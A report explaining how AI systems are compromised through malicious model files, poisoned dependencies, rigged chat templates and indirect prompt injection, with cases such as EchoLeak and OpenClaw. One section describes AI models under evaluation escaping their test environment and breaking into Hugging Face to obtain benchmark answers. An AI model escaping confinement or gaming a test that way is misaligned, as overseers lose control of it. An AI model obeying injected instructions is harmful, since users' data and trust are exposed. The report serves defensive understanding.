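# How attackers compromise AI systems through software, hardware, false images, information noise and opinion

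## What an attacker can reach in an AI system

An AI system is an information system with one or more AI models among its components. Almost all such models now learn their task from examples: engineers gather data and run a training procedure over it, which produces a large set of numbers that turns a new input into an answer. AI security is the branch of computer security that deals with people who deliberately interfere with this process or its product. Much of it is familiar, since a model runs on ordinary servers with ordinary bugs, but some of it is new. Comiter (2019), in *Attacking Artificial Intelligence*, a paper for Harvard's Belfer Center, contrasts conventional cyberattacks, which exploit correctable errors in code, with attacks that need no such error. For example, a few pieces of tape on a stop sign can make an image-recognition model report a green light although its code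 is correct. Vassilev, Oprea and colleagues (2025), in *Adversarial Machine Learning*, the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) reference on such attacks, note that the learning algorithms in wide use still have no security proofs of the kind cryptographers work with, and that developers adopt most defences because they appear to work.

The rest of this report uses an invented example in which a company offers the public an assistant that answers questions about the news. People type a question or upload a photograph, the assistant searches the web for recent articles, and a language model writes the reply. The company downloaded the model, which another firm had released, and retrains it every few weeks on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. It owns no data centre, so it rents graphics processors (GPUs), the chips that do most AI computation.

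### The parts, and who holds them

The core of the assistant fits on one line:

y = f(x; w)

Here x is everything the model receives for one answer: the question, the photograph, the articles that the search step fetched, and the company's standing instructions. The weights w are the numbers that the model learned in training. The function f is the calculation that the code prescribes, and y is the answer. Training is the search for w. Given a dataset D of examples, each an input xᵢ with a desired answer yᵢ, the training procedure adjusts w to make the total loss

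Σ L(f(xᵢ; w), yᵢ)

as small as it can, where L measures how far an answer falls from the desired one.

An attacker who wants a different y therefore has a limited number of options. They can change x, change w directly, or change D so that training produces a different w. They can change the code so that the server computes something other than f. Or they can disturb the chips, which makes the answer wrong even though every file on disk is still correct.

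The formula leaves out two groups of people who are part of the system. Users who rate y supply part of the next D, and many attackers ultimately target the readers who believe y. *Securing AI Systems* (Kiribuchi, Zenitani and Semitsu, 2025), a guide from Japan's AI Safety Institute, includes user feedback in its general picture of an AI system, where data from everyday operation flow back into fine-tuning, which is further training of an existing model on a narrower dataset. *Surveying the Operational Cybersecurity and Supply Chain Threat Landscape* (Smith and Ingram, 2025), a study from Sandia National Laboratories in the United States, divides AI systems into learned models, specialised data, software infrastructure, run-time environments and hardware. None of these categories covers people, although the study mentions human annotators as a dependency that attackers can exploit. That division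 is too narrow for the news assistant, because some of the easiest ways to attack it are through its users.

The company that runs an AI system does not control many of its parts. The training data come largely from the open web, where strangers write the pages and can sometimes buy the web addresses. Outside programmers maintain the libraries that make up most of the system's code. The starting weights come from the firm that released the original model, and anyone can download and study them. The company rents its hardware from a provider that has other customers. According to Mondaq's *A New Framework For AI Data Center Security*, NIST's 2026 draft guidance on data centres treats security as a responsibility shared by operators, tenants and model owners, with most of it on the operators. Users supply the questions and photographs, search results supply the articles, anyone with an account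 can leave a rating, and nobody controls what readers believe.

ETSI's *Baseline Cyber Security Requirements for AI Models and Systems* (2025), a European standard, divides responsibility for security among three technical roles: developers, system operators and data custodians. One firm can hold several of these roles. AI News gives the example of a financial company that fine-tunes an open-source model to detect fraud, which makes it both a developer and an operator. The news company also holds both roles, and it is probably a data custodian too because it stores the ratings.

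What an attacker can reach also depends on the stage of the system's life. ETSI divides that life into design, development, deployment, maintenance and end of life, but training, release and use are enough to describe an attacker's opportunities. During training, the data, their labels and any borrowed code are exposed. At release, the company downloads weights, converts them to a more compact format (for example, storing each number in 8 bits instead of 32) and installs them on rented machines. Someone could swap or alter the file at each handover. During use, an attacker can reach the inputs, the memory of the running machines and the ratings, which feed back into training. Vassilev and colleagues note that an attack on a system's availability may start during training, but its effects usually appear only after deployment.

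### Channel, technique and harm

A threat channel is the route by which an attacker's influence enters an AI system. The technique is how the attacker uses that route, and the harm is the result. Suppose someone publishes a web page with a hidden instruction telling AI assistants to describe a certain bank as insolvent. An assistant fetches the page and repeats the claim, and customers withdraw their money. The channel is the text the assistant reads, and the harm is the run on the bank. The technique is prompt injection, in which a model follows instructions contained in content it was given as data.

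People often use one word for an attack's channel, technique and harm, which causes confusion because these do not match one to one. Kiribuchi and colleagues trace a single harm, a model that gives wrong or degraded output, to three techniques. An attacker can poison the training data, alter an input, or use Rowhammer, the rapid repeated reading of one row of memory cells until bits in a neighbouring row change. They also link a single technique, prompt injection, to harms that range from leaked conversations to the takeover of the whole system. They avoid "jailbreak" as the name of a technique because it describes the result, a model that no longer follows its restrictions, rather than the method.

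This table gives one way into the news assistant for each channel.

| Threat channel | What it reaches, and when | One way into the news assistant |
|---|---|---|
| Software flaws | The code that computes f; at release and in use | The company loads a model file that contains hidden commands, and a stranger gains control of the server |
| Hidden instructions | x; in use | A page in the search results carries a sentence addressed to the model, which follows it |
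| Poisoned data and altered weights | D and w; in training and at release | Someone offers a tampered copy of the starting model on a download site |
| Hardware faults and leaks | w in memory and the computation itself; in use | Another tenant of the same GPU flips bits in the assistant's weights |
| False images | x; in use | A user uploads a photograph with changes too small to see, and the assistant names the wrong city |
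| Information noise | x, and later D; in use and in training | A network of websites publishes hundreds of versions of one misleading story, which push accurate reports out of the search results |
| Opinion | The ratings and the readers; in use, then in training | Organised accounts vote down accurate answers on one subject until retraining moves the assistant |

Hidden instructions and information noise can arrive in the same batch of search results, but a hidden instruction needs only one page, if the model follows it. Noise relies on many pages and contains no instructions, so a filter that looks for suspicious commands will let it through. False images and altered weights both make a model misread images, but a false image affects one answer, while altered weights can affect every user until someone replaces the file.

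### Attacks on AI, attacks with AI, attacks by AI

The table lists attacks on AI, in which the AI system is the target. In an attack that uses AI, a person uses a model against another target, for instance to write fraudulent emails. In an attack carried out by AI, an agent (a system that takes actions through software tools with little supervision) does the damage itself. News coverage tends to group all three as "AI threats".

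Standards writers have begun to separate attacks on AI systems from attacks that use AI. *Cybersecurity Framework Profile for Artificial Intelligence (Cyber AI Profile)* (Megas, Cuthill and colleagues, 2025), a preliminary draft of NIST guidance, treats protecting AI systems, resisting AI-enabled attacks and using AI in defence as distinct but overlapping jobs. Harm that AI agents cause on their own came onto the official agenda later. According to MeriTalk's *NIST Outlines AI Incident-Response Road Map*, NIST is considering one part of its incident guidance for cybersecurity incidents involving AI systems and possibly another for misuse, malfunction and unintended actions. It also plans a separate document on highly capable agents that go beyond the task their operators set.

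This report covers attacks on AI systems, but these overlap with attacks that use AI. If a web page hijacks an agent with access to a company's email, the attacker can then use the agent against the company. Opinion manipulation, the covert shaping of what many people believe or of the ratings and votes they give, routinely involves both kinds of attack. For example, an organiser might use a language model to write ten thousand comments and run the accounts that post them. If a news assistant then quotes the comments or retrains on the accounts' ratings, the campaign has also attacked an AI system, and the assistant passes the result on to readers who never saw the comments.

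### What attackers want, and what they know

Security specialists classify harm by whether it damages a system's integrity, availability or confidentiality. A system has integrity if it does what its owners built it to do, and availability if it is working and answers in reasonable time. Confidentiality means keeping secrets, which for the news assistant are its users' conversations, its private training data and whatever the company has added to the public weights. Vassilev and colleagues call this last property "privacy", as researchers who study attacks on machine learning usually do.

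Four names for types of attack recur in the literature:

- Evasion alters an input at the time of use so that a trained model gets it wrong.
- Poisoning alters training data or weights so that the model itself behaves as the attacker wants.
- A privacy attack draws out protected information about the training data, the model or the material the system can consult.
- Misuse gets round the restrictions that an owner has placed on a system, in order to obtain output that the owner forbids.

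Misuse is the odd one out, since the attacker is often the user and the victim is somebody else entirely.

Attackers can damage one property of a system by attacking another. Comiter (2019) listed degrading faith in a system as one aim of attackers, along with causing damage and hiding something. For example, an attacker could make a video alarm classify stray cats and swaying trees as intruders until the guards switch it off. A real intruder can then enter without triggering it. Each false alarm is a failure of integrity, and together they lead to a loss of availability. Similarly, an attacker could make the news assistant produce a run of embarrassing errors so that the company withdraws it, perhaps in the week before an election.

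Attackers also differ in what they know. In a white-box attack, the attacker has full access to the model's weights and can calculate how each small change to the input would affect the output, then choose the most harmful change. In a black-box attack, the attacker can only send queries, and so has to try an input, observe the answer and adjust. Vassilev and colleagues call black-box attacks the most practical because they need only the interface that every customer has. Researchers study white-box attacks mainly to see how a system holds up against the strongest possible attacker.

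In practice, the gap between attackers who have a model's weights and those who can only query it is narrower than it sounds. With enough queries, an attacker may be able to build a working imitation of a model and study that instead. Some inputs that fool one model also fool others, so an attacker can practice on a freely downloadable model before attacking a closed one. The news company has made this easy, since anyone can obtain the weights it started from. Its attackers know nearly everything about the model except what the retraining changed. The literature calls this partial knowledge grey-box access.

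Attackers can use some channels without knowing anything about the model. A person who plants a misleading article needs only a website that the assistant will find. Kiribuchi and colleagues collect studies of Rowhammer, a hardware attack, in which the attacker needs access to the physical memory and, in some studies, knowledge of the model's internals.

### A change of aims

Intruders traditionally wanted access. They entered a network, gained higher privileges, moved between machines and stole files. Smith and Ingram argue that AI is shifting their aims towards the system's output. An intruder can now slow a model down with extra computation, overwhelm its operators with false positives, or lower its accuracy until nobody can rely on it. None of this takes advanced mathematics once the intruder is inside. In one of their examples, the intruder changes the step that rescales numbers before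 they reach the model, which skews the results without altering the model. Drawing on earlier work by Apruzzese and colleagues, they judge that, for an attacker who can get in, such intrusions are often more practical than the carefully calculated inputs of the academic literature.

The argument is persuasive, but the evidence for an actual shift is thin. Smith and Ingram survey published demonstrations and add their own experience, but they do not count incidents. One of the real attacks they describe in most detail was conventional data theft. In late 2022 someone uploaded a counterfeit component of PyTorch, a widely used machine-learning library, and it copied user names, system files and the contents of home directories from the machines that installed it. Their case is stronger as a warning to defenders, because a security team that watches only for stolen files may never notice that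 a model has become slightly worse.

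## Software flaws in the code around the model

In the formula y = f(x; w), f is thousands of files of code on the news company's servers: the program that loads the weights, the libraries that do the arithmetic, the service that passes questions to the model, and the scripts that prepare new training data. A software flaw is a mistake or an unsafe design decision in such code that lets an outsider make the computer do something its owner did not intend. An attacker who finds one usually gains control of the machine and access to the files and passwords on it. They can then copy or change the weights, or take the users' conversations.

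### Model files that run code

To share a trained model, a program converts the objects in a computer's memory into a file (serialisation). Loading the model converts the file back into objects (deserialisation). Many models are shared in pickle, a file format from the programming language Python. A pickle file is a list of instructions for rebuilding the original objects, and those instructions can call other functions on the computer, including ones that run system commands. Rapid7's *From .pth to p0wned* describes this as a feature of the format that attackers increasingly abuse.

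An attacker takes a working model, adds an instruction to the file and uploads it under an attractive name. When a developer loads the file, the instruction runs with the developer's permissions, before anyone uses the model. The weights then load as usual and the model answers normally, so the developer has no reason to suspect anything.

Many of the known cases come from Hugging Face, a public site where people share models and datasets. Smith and Ingram cite more than 100 malicious models that researchers found there in early 2024, and others from early 2025 that exploited the same weakness. heise online's *Hugging Face* describes malicious models that the security firm ReversingLabs linked to malware called "nullifAI". Loading one opened a reverse shell, a connection from the victim's machine to the attacker, who could then send it commands. Smith and Ingram blame the continuing problem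 on a shortage of alternative formats and on developers who care more about performance than security. Safer formats are now common, so the first reason has weakened, but Rapid7 also found malicious PyTorch files on Hugging Face and described them in a post last updated in July 2026.

Some models also come with their own code. A new design may need functions that the standard libraries do not yet contain, so the publisher puts a script next to the weights and the user runs it to load the model. That script can do anything the user can do. In May 2026, The Hacker News (2026) reported on a repository that posed as an OpenAI release and whose loader script installed a program for stealing passwords. It reached first place on Hugging Face's trending list, with about 244,000 downloads and 667 likes in 18 hours. The attackers probably inflated those numbers to make the repository look trustworthy,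 so the download count is not a reliable measure of how many people ran the script. Investigators then found six more repositories with a similar loader, several of them under the names of well-known models. A safe format for the weights would not have protected users, because the harmful code was in a separate file.

### Corrupted dependencies

A dependency is software written by other people that a program needs to run. An installer fetches dependencies automatically, along with their own dependencies, so a large project can end up with hundreds of components that nobody on the team chose.

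In 2022, an attacker got a counterfeit PyTorch component installed by giving it the same name as the real one. PyTorch's developers kept a component called torchtriton in their own index of nightly builds, the unfinished versions that they publish for testing. The attacker uploaded a package with that name to the Python Package Index (PyPI), the public catalogue from which Python programmers install most of their software. Smith and Ingram explain that the installer used the PyPI version when a name existed in both places, so it fetched the counterfeit without the attacker having to break into PyTorch.

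The attacks of March 2026 involved a series of break-ins, beginning with Trivy, a scanner from Aqua Security that developers use to search their own software for known weaknesses. According to Aqua Security, attackers exploited a misconfiguration in Trivy's automated build system in late February and took an access token with wide privileges. The Trivy team disclosed the incident on March 1 and replaced its credentials, but over a few days instead of all at once. Aqua says in a statement that appears in Help Net Security's *LiteLLM PyPI packages compromised in expanding TeamPCP supply chain attacks* that the attackers could have used a still-valid token to read the new secrets as the team issued them.

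On March 19 the attackers published a malicious version of Trivy. Many projects run Trivy through a small helper program on GitHub, a code-hosting site, and request the helper by its version label. According to OSV's *CVE-2026-33634*, an entry in a public vulnerability database, the attackers redirected 76 of the helper's 77 labels to code that steals credentials. A project that kept requesting the same label it had used safely before now received the malware. On March 23 the attackers did much the same to tools from Checkmarx, another security company. Help Net Security attributes the attacks to TeamPCP, a criminal group that became prominent in late 2025.

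LiteLLM, a library that lets an application use models from many providers through one interface, ran Trivy in its release process. *Hardening Your LLM Dependency Supply Chain* puts its downloads at over 95 million a month. On March 24 the attackers uploaded two malicious versions of LiteLLM to PyPI. LiteLLM's *Security Update* (2026) suggests that they had taken over a maintainer's account and bypassed the project's normal release steps. The source code on GitHub stayed clean, so a programmer who reviewed it there would have found nothing wrong.

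The two versions were available for about 40 minutes before PyPI quarantined them, and they might have stayed up for much longer without a mistake by the attackers that helped expose them. The malicious code in the second version ran every time Python started, and it also started Python, so copies multiplied until the computer ran out of memory. Snyk's *How a Poisoned Security Scanner Became the Key to Backdooring LiteLLM* recounts how this froze the machine of Callum McMahon, a research scientist at FutureSearch, who traced the problem to LiteLLM and published what he found.

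The malware collected cloud credentials, database passwords, keys for logging in to other servers, and environment variables, which are settings where programs often keep secrets. LiteLLM was a good target because it connects applications to several AI providers and usually has the keys for all of them.

The LiteLLM attack affected Mercor, which recruits doctors, lawyers and other experts to produce training data for AI companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta. Nolan (2026), in *Mercor, a $10 billion AI startup*, reported that Mercor had confirmed a breach and said it was one of thousands of companies affected. Lapsus$, an extortion gang, then claimed to have taken up to four terabytes from Mercor, including source code and database records. It published samples that appeared to include internal messages and videos of contractors talking to Mercor's AI systems. It was unclear how the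 gang got the data and whether the data included the datasets of Mercor's customers.

All of this is evidence of theft. Nolan's report contains no sign that anyone altered Mercor's data, though the investigation was still under way when she wrote it. LiteLLM found no signs of compromise in its previous 20 versions, and an outside firm, Veria Labs, reviewed that finding. Copying a training dataset from a company like Mercor exposes its customers' plans, but an attacker with the same access who quietly changed a few hundred answers could affect the models those customers train next, which is called poisoning.

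Similar attacks followed. In a May 2026 campaign, attackers published malicious versions of more than 170 JavaScript packages and two Python packages, including the official library of the French AI company Mistral. LiteLLM was not affected because it contacts Mistral's service directly over the web instead of loading the library (LiteLLM, 2026). This is an argument for having fewer dependencies, although no large project can do without them.

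### Services left open to the network

An attacker may not need a malicious file or package if a company's own software accepts commands from strangers. Ray, an open-source framework from Anyscale, divides a large computation among many machines, and AI developers use it to train and serve models. Users submit jobs, which are code for the machines to run, through an interface that by default required no password. Anyone who could reach this interface over the internet could therefore run any code on the whole cluster.

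When security researchers reported this in 2023, Anyscale disputed that it was a vulnerability, saying that Ray's documentation told users to run the software only inside a network they trusted. Because of the dispute, many security scanners did not flag it. In March 2024 the security firm Oligo reported that attackers had been using the open interface for months to mine cryptocurrency and collect credentials, and named the campaign ShadowRay. In November 2025 Oligo described another campaign, in which attackers used captured clusters to find and infect others. Intruders with this access could also have altered the models on those machines, but the main documented uses were stealing computing power and secrets.

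Anyscale's argument was reasonable, since Ray is meant to run jobs. But many operators put it on the open internet, and a design that is safe only if everyone reads the documentation will leave some of them exposed. One wrong network setting on the news company's rented GPUs would be enough to expose it too.

A service can also be unsafe when strangers can reach it only through the model. Smith and Ingram describe a flaw in LangChain, a framework for connecting language models to other software. One of its components prompted a model to write a calculation and ran the result as Python code. A user who got the model to write other code could run commands on the server. The programmers had trusted the model's output, although strangers could influence it.

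### The July 2026 intrusion into Hugging Face

Attackers can also break in through the code that prepares data, as Hugging Face found in July 2026. Its site automatically processes the datasets that users upload. According to Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026), an intruder supplied a malicious dataset that exploited two flaws in this processing. A loader ran code from the dataset's author, and text in a configuration file could run as a program instead of being read as a setting. The intruder used these flaws to run code on a processing machine, then gained wider control, collected credentials and moved into several internal clusters over a weekend.

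When Hugging Face published its account of the attack on July 16, it knew from logs of more than 17,000 events that the intruder was an AI agent, but not which model was behind it. Five days later OpenAI (2026) announced that the models were its own. It had been measuring their hacking ability on a benchmark called ExploitGym, with some of their usual safeguards off. The test environment had no direct internet access, only an internal service for installing software packages. The models found a previously unknown flaw in that service and used it to reach the internet. They then inferred that Hugging Face might store the benchmark's solutions, and broke in to get them.

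*More on the OpenAI Agent's Attack on Hugging Face* (Schneier, 2026) reports that the intruder accessed five customer datasets, whose names and files suggest a connection to the benchmark. Hugging Face found no evidence of tampering with public models or datasets, and it verified that its published software packages were clean. If the intruder had wanted to alter popular models, the harm could have reached everyone who downloads from the site.

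### Rigged chat templates

A language model receives its input as one long string of text. Software therefore has to mark which part holds the owner's standing instructions, which part is the user's message, and where the reply should begin. A chat template does this job. It is a small script that comes with the weights, and it runs on every request. If u is what the user typed and T is the template, the model receives x = T(u), so

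y = f(T(u); w)

An attacker who controls T can add text to every prompt without changing a single weight.

Pillar Security (2025) demonstrated this with GGUF, a format that packs the weights, settings and template into one file for use on ordinary computers. Pillar wrote a template that adds a hidden instruction only when the user's message meets a certain condition, so casual testing doesn't reveal it. It also showed that Hugging Face's website could display a clean template while the downloaded file contained a different one. Pillar informed Hugging Face and LM Studio, a program for running models on a personal computer. The responses indicated that the platforms did not consider this a vulnerability of their own and left users to vet the models they download.

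Attackers were using the method by November 2026. ThreatRoundup's *Poisoned AI Models on Hugging Face Hid a RAT* (2026) summarises an investigation in which the security research site malspark found two separate campaigns.

*Скачанные нейросети сами предлагают запустить троян* (2026), a report on the Russian site iXBT, describes an account that uploaded two models without the usual content restrictions. Each file had a remote-access trojan, a program that gives a stranger control of the computer, attached after the weights. The software that runs such models never reads that part of the file, so the models loaded and worked normally. The models' templates were clean at first, but four days later the attacker replaced them with versions that made the model begin each answer with a command. A user who copied the command into their computer's terminal would extract and start the trojan. The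 account had also created 12 empty repositories named after models that people expected to appear soon.

The other campaign targeted AI agents with permission to run commands. When a user's message contained a common phrase, the template added a forged system instruction that told the agent to download a script and run it. Malspark could not recover the script to determine what it did.

### What the scan of Hugging Face measured

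On November 26, Malspark scanned all 3,273,389 public model repositories on Hugging Face. It read 572,184 chat templates without running them, looking for suspicious instructions and hidden executable files, and found five malicious models. People had downloaded them 2,428 times by November 27 and 2,807 times by November 29, when Hugging Face removed them, according to *免費本地AI藏致命木馬* (黃, 2026), an article in the Hong Kong outlet HK01.

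The evidence does not support the figure of more than 2,400 victims in Malspark's headline. The two models with the trojan account for 1,946 of the 2,428 downloads. Anyone who downloaded them before November 26 got a file with no command in its template, and later users still had to paste the command themselves. The other 482 downloads could do harm only where an agent had permission to run commands. The number of infected computers is unknown and could be far lower than the number of downloads.

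Five in 3.27 million is about one repository in 650,000, but this is the rate for one family of tricks on one day. The method can find an executable file at the end of a model or a template that tells an agent to download something, but it cannot find a backdoor in the weights because it never runs the model. It would probably also miss a template with a mild instruction, such as to recommend one bank over another, because the instruction would not look like an attack. Both templates in the larger campaign were clean until the day of the scan, so a check of templates alone would have found nothing a day earlier. ThreatRoundup adds that antivirus programs and pickle scanners raised no alert on the live files.

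### Code, model or input

A rigged template is hard to classify because it involves all three. Pillar calls it a backdoor in the model file, which is a fair description from the outside. Suppose the news company downloads one of two bad models. The first has altered weights and calls a certain bank insolvent whenever a question mentions it. The second has clean weights and a template that adds an instruction to do the same. Someone who can only ask questions may see identical answers from both. In the formula, the first attacker changed w, and the second changed T and therefore x.

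The template's instruction reaches the model as input, as in prompt injection. But a hidden instruction on a web page affects only the conversations in which the assistant reads that page, while the template affects every conversation that meets its condition. The template can also put its text where the owner's standing instructions belong, and developers train models to give those more weight than text from the web. The company's input filter may miss this text, because the filter usually checks what the user typed, and the template adds its text afterwards.

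The most useful way to classify attacks is by how they enter a system, which makes a malicious template a software attack. The template is a script that arrives with a download and runs on the company's machine, so the company can repair the system by replacing the script, and retraining the model would waste money. Malspark's free scanner can rebuild an infected file with a clean template and identical weights, but this would not remove a backdoor in the weights themselves.

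### Defences and their limits

Formats that hold only data remove the problem with pickle. Safetensors, a widely used one, stores a model's numbers and a description of how to arrange them, and loading it runs no code. But many libraries still accept older formats so that people can keep using old models. Keras, a library for building models, used to run custom functions in model files. Later versions have a safe mode that addresses this, but Smith and Ingram point out that Keras still loads files from version 2.12 and earlier in the old, unsafe way. An attacker can therefore supply a malicious file in the old format, and a fully updated installation will run the code in it.

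A file format can also be dangerous without running any code. The HDF Group's *When an HDF5 file points outside itself* describes another technique from the Hugging Face intrusion. HDF5, a format for scientific data, lets a file refer to data stored elsewhere. The agent uploaded valid HDF5 files that referred to private files on Hugging Face's server, and the dataset service read those files and returned their contents. HDF5 worked as designed and ran none of the agent's code. According to 黃, analysts at Spectrum Security warn that Safetensors also has a gap because it relies on a separate settings file for the chat template, which an attacker can still tamper with.

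A checksum is a short code that changes if anyone alters a file, and a digital signature ties the file to the holder of a secret key. Both protect a download from tampering on the way, but they cannot show that the signer's own systems were clean. After March 2026, LiteLLM built a new release process with isolated environments and signed images. On October 21, that process built, signed and published a malicious version that stole credentials. A user who checked the signature would have found it genuine. LiteLLM has since stopped storing a signing key, but changing how it signs would not by itself keep malicious code out of a build.

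Developers can also pin their dependencies, which means asking for one exact version instead of the latest. This protected users of LiteLLM's official server image in March. It did not protect projects that had pinned Trivy's helper by its version label, because the attackers moved the labels to different code. A commit hash cannot be moved because it identifies the exact contents of the code. However, a pinned project misses security fixes until someone updates the version.

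Isolation limits the damage when other measures fail. Heber (2026), the HDF Group's executive director, recommends giving programs that open untrusted files access to as few other files as possible, and having them refuse references to outside data unless someone has explicitly allowed them. The news company could open every new model on a machine that stores no passwords and has no internet connection. But complete isolation is hard. OpenAI's models escaped from a test environment through the one service available to them, and at Hugging Face the intruder got from a processing machine to several internal clusters. Isolation also does little against a rigged template that only distorts answers, because the assistant has to send its answers to users.

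## Instructions hidden in what a model reads

An attacker who wants to rig a chat template has to get a file onto the news company's servers. Putting an instruction into the assistant's input is easier, because the search step fetches pages that strangers wrote.

### One stream of text

Call the company's standing instructions s, and call everything from outside u, which includes the user's question and the fetched articles. The software places them end to end,

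x = s ‖ u

and cuts the result into tokens, which are words or pieces of words. Each token then becomes a list of numbers. The word "write" gets the same list whether the company or a stranger wrote it. The model calculates which token is likely to come next, adds it to the text and repeats this until the reply is complete.

The chat template marks which part of the input comes from the owner, and the model is trained to favour that part. Both measures help, but the markers are themselves input, and nothing in the model's calculation stops a sentence in an article from steering the reply as an instruction would. The company can't block the articles' influence altogether, because the assistant needs them to answer.

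Pant, Lohani and Kumar (2026), in *On the Inseparability of Instructions and Data in Shared-Embedding Sequence Models*, put a formula to the problem. Suppose someone could see the numbers inside the model and had to guess whether one piece of them came from s or from u. If both are equally common, the best possible guesser is wrong with probability

P = ½ (1 − TV)

where TV, the total variation distance, is 0 if trusted and untrusted text look identical inside the model and 1 if they never overlap. With a TV of 0.9 the guesser still errs 5% of the time. From this and two further steps the three researchers conclude that no training or filtering inside such a model can guarantee that a mere change of wording or encoding will never alter what it decides to do.

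The argument is weakest where it relies on instructions and articles overlapping inside the model. They certainly overlap at the level of single words, because they share a vocabulary. Deeper in the model, the numbers representing each word also depend on its context, and Pant and colleagues assume that the overlap remains. Their result rules out a guarantee against attacks, but it doesn't estimate how often attacks succeed or cover systems in which a separate program decides what the model may do.

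### Whose instruction it is

In a direct injection, the user types the instruction, such as telling the news assistant to drop its rule about citing sources or to reveal its standing instructions. In an indirect injection, the attacker puts the instruction in a web page, an email or a document. The attacker doesn't need an account, and the victim is a user who asked an innocent question. *Shifting from Injection to Interaction* (2026) rates the indirect kind as the greater risk because it can come from many outside sources.

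Both differ from jailbreaking, in which a user tries to get something the developer trained the model to withhold. It may involve neither company instructions to override nor outside text. In an interview with the analyst firm RedMonk, Simon Willison, the programmer who popularised the term "prompt injection" in 2022, discusses how often people confuse the two problems. Moderation keeps a model from saying bad things, while security keeps an attacker from using it to leak private data or operate tools. Microsoft draws a similar line in its severity ratings, grading prompt injection by its security impact and assessing harmful content separately. The categories can overlap, because a user may override a company's instructions to get forbidden output.

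Whether a line of text is an injection depends on what the user asked for, so no list of forbidden sentences can define one. *The Devil is in the Context* (Chang, Nikolić and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a document with a line asking the reader to send the finished report to a certain address. That line is a legitimate command if the user asked the assistant to carry out the document's instructions, but just part of the content if the user asked for a summary.

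### The flaw in Microsoft 365 Copilot

Microsoft 365 Copilot answers employees' questions from their own emails and files. In January 2025 researchers at Aim Labs found that an outsider could use it to steal a company's information by sending one email. *EchoLeak* (Reddy and Gujral, 2025), which takes its name from Aim Labs' disclosure, reconstructs the attack.

In one attack on Copilot, the attacker needed only an employee's email address. The email contained no malware and read like business correspondence, but it included an instruction meant for Copilot. The instruction had no effect until the employee later asked Copilot a question about work. Copilot's search step then retrieved the email along with internal documents, so the model received the attacker's text and the company's secrets in the same input. Following the instruction, the model wrote an answer that included an image from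 the attacker's server, with the secrets in the image's web address. To display the image, the employee's program had to request it from that address, which sent the secrets to the attacker. The employee saw at most a broken picture.

This is a "zero-click" flaw because the employee did not have to open the email or click a link, although they did have to use Copilot. Microsoft had installed a filter for injected instructions, removed outside links from answers, and limited which sites images could load from. These defenses stopped simpler versions of the attack, but the final version got past all of them.

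Aim Labs reported the flaw to Microsoft in January, and Microsoft finished fixing it on its own servers in May. In June, Microsoft published the flaw as CVE-2025-32711 and said it had no evidence that anyone had exploited it. Reddy and Gujral call this the first known case of an injection "weaponized" to extract data from a production system, but that is true only of the researchers' demonstration. Willison (2025) saw it as an extended version of an attack already found in a dozen products. He says a system is open to this kind of theft when it has the "lethal trifecta" of access to private data, exposure to text from strangers and some way to send information out.

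The news assistant reads strangers' pages and holds its users' conversations. If its replies can load images from any website, an instruction planted in a page could use an image request to send those conversations to an attacker. The company could block such images in an afternoon, which would stop theft by that route, but a planted instruction could still make the assistant falsely report that a bank is insolvent.

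### OpenClaw and the cost of permissions

Copilot could not send emails, so the attacker had to get the data out through its answer. An agent with tools makes this unnecessary. OpenClaw, an open-source personal assistant that the Austrian developer Peter Steinberger launched in November 2025, became hugely popular in late January 2026. According to Beardslee's *OpenClaw Threat Intelligence Report* (2026), it had full access to the computer's command line, stored passwords unencrypted, kept a lasting memory and accepted unvetted add-ons.

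In February, MITRE (2026), a US non-profit that maintains the ATLAS catalogue of attacks on AI, published an investigation of four OpenClaw cases, all the work of researchers. In one, the security firm HiddenLayer built a web page with hidden text that imitated the signals OpenClaw used for its own control messages. When the agent read the page, the model called a tool that could run commands without approval. The resulting script added the attacker's instructions to the agent's standing instructions, so after a single reading of the page, the attacker could keep sending the agent orders from a remote server.

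In another case, the researchers hid a prompt inside an OpenClaw add-on, which could run any code on the user's machine. They also exploited weaknesses in the add-on registry to make the add-on look trustworthy, and it was downloaded more than 4,000 times within an hour.

The remaining two cases did not depend on planted text. One researcher found hundreds of OpenClaw control panels open to the internet, much like the Ray clusters, and another found that a single click on a malicious link could let an attacker switch off the agent's safety settings and take over the computer. The report is therefore weak evidence about prompt injection but better evidence about permissions, because in every case the attacker gained so much only because the agent had broad permissions. MITRE also found that OpenClaw's memory stored web text, the user's commands and the output of add-ons in the same way, without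 recording how far to trust each, so a sentence from a web page could influence an action weeks later. MITRE's remedies include narrower permissions, human approval for destructive actions, and limits on the tools an agent may call because of untrusted material.

MITRE describes seven of the techniques as new and unique to OpenClaw, but also states that attackers or researchers had already shown all of them elsewhere. The only new thing seems to have been finding so many of them in one popular program.

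The security firm Forcepoint, whose findings appear in Help Net Security's *Indirect prompt injection is taking hold in the wild* (2026), rates a browser assistant that can only summarise as low-risk and one that can send emails, run commands or make payments as a high-impact target. This rule works well for judging the risk of stolen data and money, but it underrates the risk to a product like the news assistant, whose readers see only its summaries.

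### Is it a software vulnerability?

The Copilot flaw was like other security vulnerabilities in that an attacker could use an email to steal data, and the vendor was able to fix it. Microsoft classes prompt injection as a vulnerability and rates it critical if an attacker can steal another user's data without any action by that user. But the flaw could not be traced to a faulty line of code. The model followed an instruction in its input, as its developers had trained it to do, and nobody has a patch that would stop it from ever doing so again. Microsoft says on another page that the tools in such cases did not fail "in a conventional sense".

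Thacker (2025), in *Prompt Injection Isn't a Vulnerability*, argues that prompt injection is usually only a way to deliver an attack. He roughly estimates that in about 95% of cases, the real flaw is what the application lets the model do with the injected text. He describes an email assistant that leaks data through images, sent messages and web requests. Each leak needs a different fix, but companies that pay for bug reports have rejected such reports as duplicates because the term "prompt injection" appears in all of them.

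His exception is an AI that reviews security logs and raises alarms. If text in a log makes it ignore an intruder, the injection alone is the flaw, and the only safeguard is a person who checks everything. Attackers have already tried something similar. *The Anatomy of a Prompt Injection* (2026) mentions malware that contains text meant to manipulate AI-assisted analysis. The news assistant is also an exception, because its false answer is the harm.

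In *Is Prompt Injection a Vulnerability?*, Miessler (2025) argues against treating prompt injection as only a way to deliver attacks, since nobody describes SQL injection that way. Programs use SQL to query databases. If a website pastes a visitor's text straight into a query, the visitor can type SQL to read or change the database. Miessler sees the same confusion of commands and data in both attacks, and worries that people who accept it as unavoidable will stop looking for better designs.

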